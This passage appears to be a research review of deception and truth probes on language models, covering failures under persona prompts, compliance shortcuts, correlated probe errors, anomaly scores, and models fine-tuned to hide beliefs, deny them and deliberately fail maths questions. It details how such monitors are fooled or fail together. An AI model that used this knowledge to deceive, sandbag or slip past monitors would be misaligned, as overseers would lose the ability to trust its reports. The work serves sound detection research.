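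Aliasing doesn't always make a probe fail. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-only probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. Two probes can also resolve the ambiguity differently. The two Llama 3.1 8B probes with AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 must have ranked at least 90.6% of true-and-false pairs in opposite orders, so comparing them would probably have given a warning.

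An anomaly score on raw activations might well detect the rival trials, since the word "rival" never appears in the trusted data, but Jayabahu didn't test this. Such a detector would also have the same problem as with Bob's name, because it could flag a truthful answer to a rival as readily as a lie.

### Eight probes and a shared shortcut

Von Klinski and colleagues stress-tested truth probes that came from several research groups and used quite different training data, but nearly all of them failed the same test on one model.

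The main dataset has 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. For each question, a model gave a true answer as a helpful assistant and a false one as one of 15 personas. For example, a "dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer" was asked whether the Earth travels around the Sun once each year. When each answer kept its original system prompt, most probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama, but the prompt alone revealed which answers were false.

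The researchers then put both answers under the persona's prompt. On Llama, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and one trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Four other probes stayed between 0.819 and 0.901. A monitor using all six would therefore probably have detected substantial disagreement.

The compliance test, where only the false answer follows the formatting instruction, was different. The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones. It has nine rows because one of the eight probes has two versions.

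| What the probe learned from | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, plain text | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.514 |
| The same statements, chat format | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.170 | 0.074 | 0.285 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions | 0.069 | 0.000 | 0.026 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.393 | 0.113 | 0.795 |
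| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.141 | 0.625 | 0.990 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.032 | 0.989 | 0.355 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.046 | 0.492 | 0.970 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.956 | 0.082 | 0.551 |

On Llama, every probe except the last did worse than guessing. The last probe's disagreement with the others wouldn't be a useful signal, because that probe ranked false answers above true ones in the original persona test (AUROC 0.196) and would probably disagree with the others on ordinary inputs too.

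Von Klinski and colleagues don't report whether the probes failed on the same examples, but the AUROCs are so low that they mostly must have. The two probes trained on true and false statements misranked 93% and 89.5% of the pairs of one true and one false answer, so both must have misranked at least 82.5%. The AUROCs of the eight failing probes add up to only 1.03, so on average about seven of the eight misranked each pair. But probes that rank pairs the same way can still give a single answer log-odds with different signs, so the disagreement score is unknown.

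On Gemma 4, the AUROCs ranged from 0.026 to 0.990. The same training methods produced probes that contradicted each other on Gemma 4 but mostly shared an error on Llama. A developer couldn't assume that useful disagreement on Gemma 4 would also appear on Llama.

The probes probably use instruction compliance as a shortcut for truth. Chat models learn to be honest as part of following their developers' rules, so a false statement usually breaks a rule too. Von Klinski and colleagues separated the two by adding questions with an instruction to always give the wrong answer, and labelling the replies by whether they were true. On Llama, this raised the compliance AUROC from 0.105 to 1.000. They designed the training data to remove this cue, so the perfect score isn't surprising. The persona results are stronger evidence, with the new probe reaching an AUROC of at least 0.900 in both versions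 of the test on all three models.

On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests for known shortcuts, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt, so other shortcuts must remain.

### Would an anomaly score notice?

It's hard to say how an anomaly score would do on these tests, partly because the researchers inserted the answers into the conversation, and the model hadn't produced some of them itself. For those answers, a detector would have no mechanism behind the output to judge, but it could still measure whether the activations looked unusual.

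But the unusual answer may be the true one. In the test that separates truth from likelihood, earlier turns reward wrong answers until the model assigns a high probability to another wrong answer. The average log-likelihood was −0.001 for false answers and −4.383 for true ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 99.9% and 1%. An anomaly score that rises as answers become less likely would flag the true answers. The true answer also breaks the pattern in the compliance test.

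Persona prompts are easier to detect if the trusted set contains only ordinary assistant conversations. An anomaly score could then flag the astronomer's false answers, but it would also flag true answers given after the same prompt and much harmless fiction.

*Rift* (2026) provides some evidence that an internal score can do better than this. Its score, which needs no honesty labels, was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high for role-play lies as for honest answers to the same questions in three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But a monitor usually has only one answer to each question, and without a second answer for comparison, the score did not distinguish deception from uncertainty on the smallest model. The score also does not measure distance to trusted examples, so the result is only weak evidence about anomaly scores.

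### Choosing probes that can disagree

Probes trained on the same data can make the same errors, so it helps to know which changes to a probe's training make a difference. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying four parts of the method. Each probe learned to distinguish the model's activations under an honest system prompt from those under a deceptive one, with the same factual statements as replies in both cases.

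| What they varied | Share of variance in AUROC explained |
|---|---|
| The pair of system prompts | 70.6% |
| The layer | 2.7% |
| The set of facts | 2.5% |
| Which tokens the probe reads | 0.6% |

On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. This is a bad sign for detectors whose probes differ mainly by layer, like the one Mallen and colleagues built. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the analysis on Gemma covered only three layers and measured overall accuracy, and two probes with the same AUROC can still disagree on many inputs.

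Probes built from different prompts can still give similar scores. In one study, researchers wrote prompts for 16 types of deception and compared the resulting probes' scores on ten datasets. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, had pairwise correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Using all six would give a monitor little more information than using one. However, the correlations cover honest and deceptive responses together, so they don't measure whether the probes make the same errors.

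Using the test labels to choose the best of the 16 probes for each dataset would have raised the average AUROC from 0.689, for a standard probe, to 0.797. A probe selected in advance for its average performance reached only 0.721. Varied probes can therefore contain useful information even when a developer doesn't know which one to trust, and disagreement might help in that situation.

### Checking what the model believes

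A probe can look wrong because the label is wrong, especially when the label marks lies, which depend on what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a default assistant. This suits their purpose because a falsehood can harm users whether or not a persona "believes" it. But a probe that correctly tracked the persona's belief would fail their test. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

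Models fine-tuned to lie pose a similar problem. A model trained to say the sky is green might now believe it, or might only have learned to say it. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of such models in *Did you lie?* and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. One earlier model, trained to treat every user as a woman while denying it, still assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations.

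The researchers therefore trained 13 new models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, that write out their hidden beliefs in their reasoning and deny them in their answers. Some secretly assume the user's gender, and others deliberately fail maths questions. The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested whether the belief affected new tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of such cases with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6.

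The table compares three detectors on prompted lies and on lies from these trained models. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
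| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked many lies above honest answers (AUROC 0.75), so much of its loss of accuracy probably came from a badly placed threshold. The researchers had set every threshold using ordinary conversations. If these thresholds were too high for the trained models, the detectors would all label most lies honest, even if their scores differed.

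The detectors also failed for different reasons. When a model got its secret about the user's gender from a prompt rather than from training, the "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the other two detectors stayed near 0.5. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have caused the "Did you lie?" probe's failure but not the other two. Cooney and colleagues don't report how often the detectors missed the same lies.

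The best detector on the trained models was a language model that read their reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favours this detector. In any such test, someone must detect a model's real belief before they can prove that it is lying. The test therefore leaves out lies that no method can recognise, which are the ones most likely to make every detector fail together.

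Mistaken labels can also make independent errors look shared. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the labels in a dataset that pressures models to give wrong answers to hazardous science questions. The reviewing model disagreed with 13% of the labels on honest responses and 34% of those on lies, though it may have made mistakes too.

Suppose two detectors make independent errors, and each misclassifies 10% of lies and 10% of honest answers. If 34% of the responses labelled as lies are really honest, each detector will seem to miss 37% of lies, and both will seem to miss the same 28%. If the apparent errors were independent, that overlap would be only 14%. Their correlation is 0.61, although the real errors are uncorrelated. The detectors still disagree on 18% of these responses, because labels don't affect their outputs. The mislabelling therefore makes disagreement seem to overlook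 many more shared errors than it really does.

Even with correct labels for lies, probes can miss harmful models. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), several probes that catch a lying model miss one that rationalises its harmful behaviour.

None of these studies tested an anomaly score on the trained models, and how well one would work depends heavily on the trusted set. If a model always denies knowing the user's gender and the trusted set includes some of those denials, another denial should look normal. If the trusted set covers only unrelated topics, the denial might look unusual, but so might an honest answer about the user's age.

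### Disagreement without deception

Probes and models can also disagree for harmless reasons. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, studied this early on with two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They asked the models factual questions, trained a probe to judge whether an answer was correct, and compared the two sets of probabilities. They found three kinds of disagreement:

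- In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain.
- In "heterogeneity", the model and the probe are each more accurate on different questions.
- In "deception", the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The researchers use this name to match earlier work and don't claim that the model intends to deceive.

Most disagreements occurred when the model or the probe was uncertain. Of the three datasets, only CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, had many cases of "deception", and it also had many probe errors. The probes' main advantage was better calibration, meaning that their probabilities were closer to how often they were right.

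Liu and colleagues also took a weighted average of the probabilities from the model's output and the probe, choosing the weight on separate examples. The average beat the probe alone in four of six tests. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the average 90.5%. The gain shows that the model's output and the probe made partly different mistakes. However, both assess the answer, and neither measures whether the model's processing was unusual.

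A newer example shows how common harmless disagreement can be. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. A monitor that compared the probe with the answer would have flagged roughly half of all inputs.

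The model was biased towards "yes", and nothing suggests that it was hiding anything. Its score for "yes" was always higher than its score for "no", and the average gap was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The gap was still usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887. Subtracting one constant from every gap raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In Qwen3 8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the score gap's. A monitor can therefore avoid many false alarms by correcting for such a bias before comparing a probe with the model's output.

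Probes can also disagree when a model is honest. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples, a model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but a standard deception probe flagged the answer. A probe trained on overt lies correctly rated it honest. The researchers suspect that the standard probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

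An anomaly score might help dismiss some of these alarms. A constant bias towards "yes" would also be present on trusted questions, so a detector fitted to them should treat it as normal. A rule that requires both signals would then not flag the answer. The score is less likely to help in the Boeing case. If the trusted set contains no corporate role-play, the prompt itself could raise the anomaly score, and both signals would then flag a truthful answer.
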